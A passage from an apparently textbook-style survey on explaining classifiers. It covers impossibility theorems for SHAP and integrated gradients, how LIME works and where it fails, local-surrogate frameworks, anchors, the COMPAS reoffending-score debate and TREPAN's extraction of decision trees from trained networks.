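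Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2024, study two properties that SHAP and integrated gradients share:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the applicant's score minus the average score over the baseline. This is the efficiency axiom of the Shapley value.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate terms, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), each feature's attribution depends only on its own term, as if that term were the whole model.

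This linearity condition is narrower than the Shapley axiom of the same name because it covers only models without interactions. Integrated gradients are complete only for models that are smooth enough along the line. The original 2017 paper stated this result too generally, and later papers corrected it.

Together, the two properties determine the attribution for any model that is a sum of separate terms. The attribution for feature j is its term's value for the applicant minus the term's average over the baseline, fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)], which is the same calculation as for the scorecard.

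### Three models with the same attribution

Suppose the bank now measures history in years and calculates its score by adding separate terms. An applicant has been a customer for two years, and the baseline is a customer of eight years. She wants to know whether waiting another year would help. The table gives the history term in three possible models. In each model, the term follows a straight line between the points shown.

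| History term | 1 year | 2 years (applicant) | 3 years | 8 years (baseline) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising near her | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Flat near her | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Falling near her | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

Every complete and linear method gives her history −0.3 in all three models, because 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Waiting a year would raise her score by 0.1 in the first model, leave it unchanged in the second and lower it by 0.1 in the third. Anyone who sees only the −0.3 cannot tell which model the bank uses.

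Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such models can be built for any attribution one likes. They fix the model's behaviour near the applicant, then change it elsewhere until the baseline's average gives the desired number. In the table, lowering the eight-year value from 0.5 to 0.2 would change all three attributions to zero, and lowering it to 0 would change them to +0.2, without affecting the model's behaviour near the applicant. A positive attribution therefore does not imply that increasing the feature would raise the score, and a zero does not imply that the feature has no effect. Researchers do draw such conclusions, and Bilodeau and colleagues quote a 2021 study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival.

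They state their main theorem in the language of hypothesis testing. The null hypothesis might be that the score rises with the feature near the applicant, and the alternative that it falls. A test is any rule that looks at the attribution and rejects the null hypothesis with some probability. Its specificity is the probability that it correctly keeps the null hypothesis, and its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly rejects it. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis in question. For any complete and linear method,

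specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss, which ignores the attribution, achieves equality, with 0.5 on each side, and no way of reading the attribution can improve on this trade-off.

The proof is short once there is a rising model and a falling model with the same attribution. A user who sees that attribution must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability p for both models. The user is then right about the falling model with probability p and about the rising one with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, and the worst cases over larger sets of models can be no higher.

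The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must include a value of the feature outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, and one such training example is enough. Second, the class of possible models must include ones that behave in the specified way near the applicant and are made of straight pieces elsewhere. Large enough neural networks with ReLU units, a common type that outputs either its input or zero, can reproduce any function made of straight pieces.

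Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes, the plain gradient can always separate features that matter from features that don't. Complete and linear methods still can't guarantee anything better than guessing, because even a distant baseline affects their attributions, however small the changes are.

### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a theorem about all possible models does not show that training produces the problematic ones. They used five standard tables of data (on wine, credit approval, chess, *E. coli* proteins and the age of abalone) and three sets of images (handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and picked 20 test cases at random.

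They tested two uses of the attributions. For recourse, meaning a change to the input that would improve the outcome, they asked whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more. For spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray, they asked whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. To find the true answers, they shifted one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range in either direction and recorded the output. They then checked how well the attributions predicted those answers at 40 thresholds.

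SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Three simpler local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input) and LIME. They failed in many other cases, and nobody could have known in advance which ones. On images, every method was close to guessing. But each feature was a single pixel, and people rarely use a saliency map to learn what one pixel does, so the image results are less relevant to how people use these methods.

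The recourse results may also depend partly on the test's rule for interpreting scores, which treated a high positive attribution as a sign that raising the feature would help. Integrated gradients multiply a feature's average gradient by the applicant's value minus the baseline value, so if the baseline is the average applicant, a feature that always helps gets a negative score for everyone below average. For example, if each year of history adds 0.1, someone with two years gets −0.3 against an average of five, which under the test's rule could imply that a longer history hurts. A baseline that sets every feature to its minimum avoids this problem because nobody is below it. That baseline generally did better in the experiments, though it was also often near chance. The objection does not apply to the theorem, which covers every way of interpreting the scores, including ones that correct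 for the applicant's position.

### Asking the classifier directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the classifier on altered inputs to answer it. They analyse this approach for spurious features. The user draws n random inputs from the neighbourhood and declares that the features matter if any of the outputs changes. If the features have no effect, the user never sees a change, so specificity is perfect. If they can change the output by at least ε, the sensitivity is

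1 − (1 − (2ε/(Lδ))ᵖ)ⁿ

where p is the number of features varied together, δ is the size of the neighbourhood and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change.

In their example, the user wants to know whether changes of up to 5 per cent in the features can move the output by more than 1 per cent, and L is 1, so 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.4. With a single feature, five queries give a sensitivity of 92 per cent. With ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, each query has only about one chance in 10,000 of landing where the effect shows, and reaching 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 queries. By the same formula, twenty features would need more than 200 million. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no procedure can do much better in the worst case without using information about the model's structure.

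These drawbacks matter less for a refused loan. The lender owns the classifier, can run it as often as it likes and usually needs to vary only the few features that an applicant could change. At the invented bank with yes-or-no features, three queries test every change the refused applicant could make to a single feature, and one of them shows that a long history would have got her the loan. The Court of Justice suggested that this type of information might satisfy CK's right to an explanation.

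### Advice that must sometimes jump

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove a different limit. They treat an attribution as advice about which direction to move in, and assume a person can change her input only by a limited amount δ, and perhaps only in certain ways, since age can't fall and some features change together. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if, whenever some change is both within the person's reach and good enough for her purposes, it points towards such a change. They call a method robust if it is continuous, so that a tiny change in the input never makes the attribution jump. Robustness appeals to people who think similar applicants should get similar advice.

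They prove that for any measure of benefit that depends only on the classifier's outputs before and after the change, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties. Their example, which grew out of van Erven's frustrating attempts to get a Dutch railway card, is a simple program that checks profile photographs for contrast. It accepts a photograph if d² is large enough, where d is the difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background.

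Suppose the program requires d² to be at least 1, and the user can change d by at most 1.2. If the person is somewhat lighter than the background, with d = 0.9, the user can succeed only by lightening the person further. If d = −0.9, the user can succeed only by darkening the person. A recourse-sensitive method must therefore return a positive number in the first case and a negative one in the second. If the method is also continuous, it must return zero for some photograph in between. Zero means changing nothing, so that photograph stays rejected even though the user could have fixed it.

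On such a model, no method can both be continuous and always offer recourse. SmoothGrad is continuous, so it fails to offer recourse on some models. Counterfactual explanations that find the nearest successful change always offer recourse if it is within reach, so a small change in the input sometimes changes the explanation abruptly. Fokkema and colleagues also give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients.

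The jump seems the lesser problem for an applicant. Two people with nearly identical photographs might get opposite advice, but the advice would work for both. Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning a set of attributions instead of one, which here would mean telling the user to make the person either lighter or darker. The conflict also disappears for some restricted types of model, such as linear ones, where the helpful direction is the same for everyone. Fokkema and colleagues' result is narrower in one respect than Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which applies to any applicant, because the problem arises around the points where the best direction switches.

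### How far the theorems reach

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any reading of the attributions will fail for some model in a rich class. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show that a particular bank's model is one of those failures. They partly address this limitation with a family of very simple models of one feature, axⁿ − x, that is too small for their theorem to apply. When they draw a at random from a normal distribution and choose a suitable baseline, the sign of any complete and linear attribution disagrees with the direction of the model between a quarter and a half of the time. Their experiments extend the point to small trained networks. Neither result shows how often the attributions would mislead applicants to a real lender, whose model might produce misleading attributions much less often.

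An applicant can learn much more from an attribution if she knows something about the model. If the applicant with two years of history knew that the bank's model was linear, she could divide −0.3 by the six years between her and the baseline customer and conclude that each year was worth 0.05. If she knew only that a longer history never lowers the score, she could rule out the falling model in the table but not the flat one. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) generalizes this idea. It calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the classifier behaves beyond what the prediction already reveals, and it points out that a faithful explanation can fail this test. For example, the gradient of a classifier built from decision trees is accurate but, like the gradient of a bare decision, is zero wherever it exists. A lender that wants its attributions to support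 advice should therefore disclose what type of model it uses, and preferably choose a type for which the advice follows from the attributions.

A defender of SHAP could also reply, correctly, that the method only divides up the difference between a score and a baseline and was never a guide to action. This fits the CFPB's commentary quite well, since the commentary concerns where the applicant fell furthest behind a group, not what she should do next. But this limit also means that SHAP values alone don't provide the information that the Court of Justice suggested for CK. It is also hard to keep users from reading the values as advice, since someone who learns that "length of history" counted against her will naturally infer that a longer one would help.

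The reasons also depend on the attribution method. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A lender could therefore change the reasons it gives by switching methods. Sarpong and Commey's survey ends with a ten-item checklist, built around five choices, for anyone who reports attributions.

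| Choice | Question it answers | Example of a method it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | SHAP |
| Reference | Compared with whom or what? | Integrated gradients |
| Path | By what route from the reference to the input? | Integrated gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME |
| Conservation rule | What quantity does the method pass back through the network? | Methods that share out the score layer by layer |

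Not every choice applies to every method. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns how little a user can infer from a method's result when the method satisfies two conditions, both of which SHAP satisfies. Sarpong and Commey loosely describe the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once.

Following the checklist would make a refusal notice less misleading, but the applicant would still need the result of querying the classifier directly to learn what change would reverse the decision.

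## The wolf and husky classifier and approximation around one case

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) runs a classifier on many altered copies of one input and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) and tried it on a classifier they had deliberately trained badly.

Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. An existing image network, Google's Inception, turned each photograph into activations, and they trained a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) on those activations to separate the two animals. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever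 the animal's colour, position or pose.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow, labelled "husky", and a husky in snow, labelled "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the most important parts of each picture, and answered again. Three evaluators decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

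| Out of 27 students | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Named snow or background | 12 | 25 |

The students were right to lose trust, and the 60 extra photographs independently confirm that the classifier relied on snow. But the study is a weak test of LIME. The experimenters had planted the flaw, so they knew in advance what a good explanation should highlight. The snow was easy to see, both mistakes pointed to it, and 12 students had mentioned it before seeing the explanations. No control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students may have noticed the snow only because they got a second look. The study also didn't show anyone explanations of a sound classifier, so we can't tell whether highlighted patches would have lowered trust in a sound classifier too.

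Another experiment in the same paper used a flaw that nobody had planted. A classifier trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. It was right on 94.0 per cent of held-out posts but only 57.3 per cent of pages from religious and atheist websites. A version trained on cleaned data scored 88.6 and 69.0 per cent, so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. Crowd workers who compared explanations of the two usually picked the better one, and did so more often with LIME than with a simpler method that removes the most influential words one by one. This is better evidence than the wolf and husky experiment that LIME is useful, at least when the features are words whose relevance people can judge.

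### How LIME works

For an image, LIME takes five steps:

1. Split the image into patches of similar colour, known as superpixels.
2. Make altered copies by switching patches off at random, which means painting over them.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score for the class in question.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few patches to the recorded scores.

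The fitted model is the solution to

ξ(x) = argmin L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The method applies the general recipe for a surrogate to altered copies of one image x. It chooses the simple model g that minimises the sum of L, its mismatch with the classifier's score f, and Ω, a penalty for complexity. Each altered copy z has a matching list z′ of ones and zeros that records which patches are on. The simple model takes only this list as input, while the classifier takes the whole altered image. L adds up the squared differences between the two models' outputs, each weighted by the copy's closeness to x, πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω is zero for models that use up to K patches and infinite for any others. An exact solution would take too long, so Ribeiro and his co-authors choose the K patches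 with the lasso, a type of regression that sets many weights to zero, and then fit the weights of those patches by least squares.

The software differs from this description. According to Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, it makes 1,000 copies by default, replaces each hidden patch with its average colour, keeps a weight for every patch and usually displays the five largest positive weights. They also derive the values that the weights approach as the number of copies grows. If all copies count equally, a patch's weight approaches the average score with the patch visible minus the average score with it hidden.

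This formula makes the weights depend on how the image is divided into patches. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 1 if all p patches covering a certain shape are visible, and 0 otherwise. Each of those patches then gets a weight of 1/2^(p−1). If the shape lies in one patch, that patch gets a weight of 1. If the software splits the shape into four patches, each gets 1/8, although hiding any one of them would still lower the score from 1 to 0.

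Patches also limit what LIME can express. Ribeiro and his co-authors give the example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", a decision that no list of present and absent patches can explain.

### A surrogate presented as an attribution

LIME presents its surrogate's weights as a feature attribution, so the students in the wolf study saw only highlighted patches, which don't show how well the surrogate predicts the classifier's scores. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) includes an image for which LIME's surrogate accounts for almost none of the variation in those scores. Ribeiro and colleagues had suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits and reporting it to users, which would reveal such cases.

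"Why Should I Trust You?" also tests LIME's attributions on sparse logistic regressions and decision trees, which are simple enough to read directly. These classifiers judged product reviews using at most ten words per review, and LIME found more than 90 per cent of those words on average. This is direct evidence that LIME's attributions are faithful, but only for models that hardly need a separate explanation.

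Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of weighted sum, but with the Shapley weights from the loan example and no penalty for complexity. With ten patches, a copy with one patch on, or one patch off, counts 70 times as much as a copy with five on, whereas LIME's weights fall as more patches are switched off. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the choice of weights significantly changes how the methods divide credit for non-linear effects. Lundberg and Lee use the regression to estimate all the values jointly, which gives more accurate results for the same number of queries than computing each one from the classical formula.

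### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend this connection to eight attribution methods. In their framework, an explanation is the model

g* = argmin E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

where x₀ is the input, ξ is a random change to it, ℓ is a loss that measures the mismatch between f and g, and E is the average over the changes. The loss must average zero exactly when f and g agree on all the altered inputs (or, for gradients, agree up to a constant). All eight methods use a weighted sum for g and differ only in the changes and the loss.

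| Method | How the input changes | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Small random amounts added to the features | Scores |
| SmoothGrad | Small random amounts added to the features | Gradients |
| Gradient | The same, as the amounts shrink to zero | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | The whole input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | The same, with the number close to 1 | Gradients |
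| LIME | Features switched off, with LIME's closeness weights | Scores |
| Kernel SHAP | Features switched off, with Shapley weights | Scores |
| Occlusion | One feature singled out at a time | Scores |

The gradient methods belong in the table because they also fit a weighted sum to the classifier, though they look least like surrogates. The gradient of a weighted sum is its list of weights, which is the same everywhere. The single list that best matches many different gradients, in squared error, is their average. SmoothGrad averages the classifier's gradients over small random changes to the input. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero averages them over shrunken copies of the input and multiplies the result by the input's values.

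Many attributions are therefore local surrogates, even when their inventors didn't design them as such. Han and her co-authors list several methods that don't fit this account, including Grad-CAM, which builds saliency maps from a network's inner layers.

They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d(f,G) be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another in which its error is at least d(f,G). This is because every simple model has an error at least that large on some input, and any neighbourhood containing that input will do.

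The loan classifier showed the same conflict on a small scale. The surrogate fitted to the refused applicant's neighbours matched their scores exactly but failed on two other applicants. The surrogate fitted to all eight applicants was slightly wrong for every applicant.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the second neighbourhood may be far from any input the user cares about. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* offers the stronger conjecture that a classifier has useful local explanations for all inputs only if it is already simple.

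Han and her co-authors propose choosing between methods with a check called model recovery. If the classifier is itself a weighted sum, the explanation should return its weights. For continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass. The other five return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. This product correctly gives the feature's contribution compared with a value of zero, so it is a failure only for someone who wants to know the effect of a small change. For yes-or-no features, only methods that switch features on and off are suitable.

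In their experiments on a neural network that predicts life expectancy, which explanation methods did best depended largely on the test. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and the two methods that multiply by the input did best when the test replaced features with zero. The gradient and SmoothGrad did best when it added small random amounts to the features instead.

### Random samples and wide neighbourhoods

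Two runs of LIME on the same input can give different explanations because the software draws the altered copies at random. *Green LIME* (2025) reviews criticism of the method and finds that this instability is the most common complaint. For example, *S-LIME* (2021) applied LIME repeatedly to one prediction by a model trained on breast cancer data, and the runs selected different features, with even the top three in different orders. Fixing the random seed makes the runs agree, but only because they all use the same sample. Drawing more copies helps, though it is hard to know in advance how many are enough.

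Theory gives little guidance on that number. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the weights settle with enough copies, but the number that guarantees this grows with the seventh power of the number of patches and with e^(4/ν²), where ν is the width of the neighbourhood. At the default width of 0.25, the second factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. The weights may settle with far fewer copies in practice, and in one of their examples 1,000 were enough to match the predicted values closely.

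Tan and colleagues blame the closeness weights. With 20 patches and a width of 0.25, they calculate that a copy with half its patches hidden has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and only about two random copies in 100,000 have at most one patch hidden. Nearly all the queries therefore contribute almost nothing, and the penalty on large weights in the explanation pulls it towards zero. They propose drawing nearby copies more often, instead of drawing copies evenly and then discounting most of them. As the number of queries grows, this method converges to the same explanation as LIME, but it needs far fewer queries to get close.

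But their diagnosis depends on the distance formula. Garreau and Mardaoui report that the software uses cosine distance, under which a copy with half its patches hidden keeps about half the weight of the original image. The weights are then not vanishingly small, but the neighbourhood is hardly local, because a typical copy is missing half the picture. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists random sampling, the choice of sample size and width, and differences in how credible the explanations are from one input to another as separate sources of uncertainty.

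Tan and his co-authors also propose making small random changes to the original image, which requires no replacement colour and describes the classifier's behaviour near that image more accurately. But small changes to the pixels won't show whether the classifier needs the snow, because that question is about a large change, so a narrower neighbourhood is better only for some questions.

### Hidden patches and unnatural images

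LIME hides a patch of an image by covering it with a colour, which serves as the baseline. The 2016 paper describes greying patches out, which hides snow. The software's later default replaces each patch with its own average colour, so a patch of even white snow stays white. Garreau and Mardaoui warn that a patch can get a weight near zero for this reason even though the classifier relies on it. The default could therefore miss the classifier's reliance on snow, the flaw that made LIME famous. *LIMEtree* (2020) found that painting patches black changed the explanation of a husky photograph, even with the same random choice of patches.

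Masking with strong colours causes the opposite problem, because the classifier may react to the colour itself. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) shows an image that a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, misclassifies no matter which small part is masked. The paper found that this bias can make LIME's explanations inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones.

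One response is to fill the gaps with realistic content. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) examined 100,000 altered copies of 200 photographs. With grey patches, the classifier's top answers were heavily skewed towards a few classes such as "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze". When a generative model filled the patches, the answers were spread almost evenly over the classes, and the explanations changed less when the number of patches rose from 50 to 150. The filled images look less odd, but the explanation may now miss the classifier's reliance on a background such as snow. If snow surrounds a hidden patch, the generative model will probably fill it with more snow, and the classifier's score will barely change.

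Another reply is to correct the classifier's outputs rather than change the masked images. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) measures how far masking shifts the overall frequency of each predicted class, then adjusts the output probabilities. The method needs no access to the model's internals. Strictly speaking, though, the attributions then describe the adjusted classifier rather than the one in use.

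### How much masking can reveal

Better sampling may not be enough if the queries carry too little information. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat the explanation as a message that the explainer has to decode from the classifier's answers. If k of d patches matter, identifying them takes log₂ C(d,k) bits. With 2 relevant patches out of 12, there are 66 possible pairs, or about 6 bits. Each query supplies at most some number of bits C, the capacity. If the task requires more than C bits per query, the probability of getting the exact set wrong approaches 1 as the problem grows, whatever the method of analysis. A necessary condition for success is roughly

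T > (k/C) · log₂(d/k)

where T is the number of queries. Finer patches therefore require more queries.

In a simulation with 12 patches, an exhaustive search over all 66 pairs began to succeed at close to the theoretical minimum number of queries. The lasso, which resembles LIME, needed more queries, and ordinary regression, which resembles Kernel SHAP, needed even more. Some of LIME's failures therefore come from its fitting method rather than a lack of information.

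Karakaya and Ercetin also simulated a simple model that added up the brightness of an astronaut's face in a photograph. With 300 queries, the recovered explanation was accurate when the patches were few and large, and became useless as their number approached 300. This fits the theory, but ordinary regression also becomes unreliable when it has as many unknown weights as measurements, so the result is not strong evidence for the information limit.

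The limit also depends on noise. Most classifiers always give the same answer for the same input, and if such a classifier were a weighted sum of patches, d + 1 well-chosen queries would reveal every weight. Karakaya and Ercetin treat the classifier's departures from a weighted sum as random noise, which is a simplification. Their theorem also concerns recovery of the exact set, so an explanation that includes most of the snow would count as an error. Using fewer, larger patches is still sound advice when the number of queries is fixed.

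### Rules and sufficient parts

The inventors of LIME later proposed an alternative that states where an explanation applies. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explain a prediction with a rule, such as "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the prediction is positive". A rule A that holds for the input x is an anchor if

P(f(z) = f(x) | A holds for z) ≥ τ

where z is a randomly altered input and τ is usually 0.95. This probability is the rule's precision, and its coverage is the share of altered inputs to which it applies. The search adds one condition at a time, samples until it can tell which candidates are most precise, and returns the qualifying rule with the largest coverage that it finds.

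In one study, 26 students predicted what classifiers would do on new cases and could answer "I don't know". After one explanation of an income classifier, students using anchors answered 43.1 per cent of cases and were right on all of them, while those using LIME answered 89.2 per cent and were right on 68.3 per cent of those. After two explanations, accuracy on the cases they answered was slightly higher with LIME, at 89.9 per cent compared with 87.4 per cent for anchors. Anchors mainly helped people recognise when an explanation did not apply. They are less helpful near a decision boundary, where one anchor needed nine conditions and applied to hardly anyone else.

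An explanation is sufficient in the strict sense if every input that contains the selected part receives the same label, whereas an anchor allows some exceptions. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, prove that a method can supply sufficient explanations for all inputs if and only if no input is contained in another with a different label. For example, the review "great" is positive, but "not great" contains it and is negative, so neither the whole of the first review nor any smaller part of it is sufficient for its label.

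They found such pairs in nine of ten datasets of molecules, proteins and text. In a collection of film-review phrases, 21 per cent of entries were contained in an entry with the opposite label, partly because the collection includes fragments of longer sentences. For at least one phrase, no explanation could guarantee the label with more than 86 per cent probability across the dataset, which is below the usual threshold for an anchor. Anchors can still reach 95 per cent on such a phrase because the text version of the method replaces words without adding any, so it never turns "great" into "not great". An anchor's precision therefore applies only to the altered inputs the method samples, which don't cover everything people write.

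Photographs of a fixed size do not have this problem, because none contains another as a part. A sufficient explanation always exists for them, but in the worst case it is the entire photograph. For the wolf classifier, the theorem guarantees that some part of each photograph is enough to determine the answer, but that part may be too large to show that the classifier relies on snow.

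## Reoffending scores and approximation of a whole model

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, now called equivant, keeps the formula secret. The software combines criminal records with answers to a long questionnaire and returns scores from 1 to 10 for several risks, including a new offence and a new violent offence. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) evaluates four years of the tool's use there.

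Outsiders cannot read the COMPAS formula or run the program on altered copies of a case, as LIME does, but they can obtain large tables of defendants and their scores. A simple model fitted to a whole table is called a global surrogate.

### ProPublica's analysis

The news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to get two years of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them with criminal records. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (ProPublica, 2016) describes the results. Part of the analysis checked the scores against whether defendants reoffended over the next two years.

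| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Scored medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those scored medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica also fitted a surrogate, a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants, to predict whether COMPAS had rated each one medium or high instead of low. Its inputs were race, sex, age group, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. The coefficient for being Black was 0.477, and ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white ones to get a higher score, other things being equal.

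The 45 per cent figure describes a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no later offence. The regression estimates his chance of a medium or high score at 18 per cent if he is white and 26 per cent if he is Black. With five prior offences, the chances rise to 45 and 57 per cent, so the Black defendant is only 26 per cent more likely to get a medium or high score.

Northpointe rejected both parts of the analysis. It used a different definition of fairness, and it said ProPublica had misspecified the regression and miscalculated the ratios. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had not shown COMPAS to be racially biased. Northpointe, now called equivant, adds in *Continuing the Conversation On Bias* that the assessment data do not include race.

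ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends the regression as a test of whether race was related to high scores after accounting for age, sex and criminal history. On that reading, ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right, because a formula that doesn't include race can still give Black defendants higher scores than white defendants with similar records, for instance through questions about work.

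### The evidence on age

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin treats the regression as an attempt to explain COMPAS and objects that one model can match another's scores while using different features. Because age and criminal history both correlate with race in the data on reoffending, a surrogate might predict the scores well from race even if COMPAS itself used only age and criminal history.

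Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, looked for evidence of this by reconstructing part of the formula. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the violence score as

−w₁·(age) − w₂·(age at first arrest) + w₃·(history of violence) + w₄·(vocation and education) + w₅·(history of noncompliance)

with secret weights. Consider people whose first arrest is the current one and who have the lowest possible values on everything else. Their two ages are equal, so if the guide is right, their scores should fall along a straight line as age rises. They should also have the lowest scores of anyone their age. The bottom edge of a plot of all scores against age should therefore be straight.

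The edge was curved. For the general reoffending score, it dropped by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, 0.032 from then until 50, and 0.021 after that. The violence score fell much faster among the youngest defendants, by about 0.205 points a year up to age 22.

Rudin and her co-authors then subtracted this age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder with four statistical methods, with and without race. Adding race reduced the errors only slightly for all four methods and both scores. For the general score, the typical error of the best method fell from 0.520 to 0.506. The researchers concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are taken into account. Because the errors fell in every case, the results suggest that a small association with race remains.

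ProPublica's published table sorts defendants into three age groups, so their criticism that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age is incorrect. A version of the objection still holds, because the groups are wide. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, which puts both in the middle group. On the reconstructed curve, the raw score differs by about 0.34 points between those ages. A regression that treats the two ages as equal can wrongly attribute some of that difference to race.

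The reconstruction has weaknesses, most of which Rudin and her co-authors acknowledge. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, so they could not check that their lowest-scoring people had the lowest values on those items. Nobody outside the company can check the curve either. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), they quote the company's reply that the guide's formula was an informal description and that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. They take this as a sign that the score does transform age, as they had conjectured.

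The company also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and her co-authors had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship between the scores and criminal history. This weakens their earlier finding that COMPAS hardly seemed to depend on criminal history, and shows how easily a small difference in the data can mislead someone reconstructing a secret formula.

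### How TREPAN copies a network

Someone who can run the classifier has a much better starting point than a fixed table of scores. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, a method that turns a trained neural network into a decision tree by asking the network to classify cases. TREPAN first replaces the labels on the training examples with the network's own answers, so that the tree learns to copy the network. It then grows the tree by repeating four steps:

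1. **Choose where to grow.** TREPAN picks the end point (leaf) with the largest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of cases that arrive there and fidelity is measured on those cases alone. A leaf with 40 per cent of cases and 90 per cent fidelity scores 0.04. A leaf with 10 per cent of cases and 50 per cent fidelity scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands that one first.
2. **Generate more cases.** Ordinary tree-building runs short of examples near the bottom of the tree. TREPAN makes up new cases that satisfy all the conditions on the way to the leaf and has the network classify them, until it has at least 1,000.
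3. **Choose a split.** It finds the best single yes-or-no condition, then tries adding others. The resulting split has the form "at least m of these n conditions".
4. **Decide whether to stop.** A new branch stays a leaf if further queries show, with high confidence, that nearly all the cases reaching it belong to one class. The whole tree stops growing at a size limit, which was 15 splits in the experiments.

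A split such as "at least two of: under 25, more than three prior offences, unemployed" keeps the tree short, because an ordinary tree would need several splits to cover the three pairs of conditions that satisfy this rule.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets and compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the correct labels. They measured accuracy and fidelity on examples kept out of training.

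| Dataset | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
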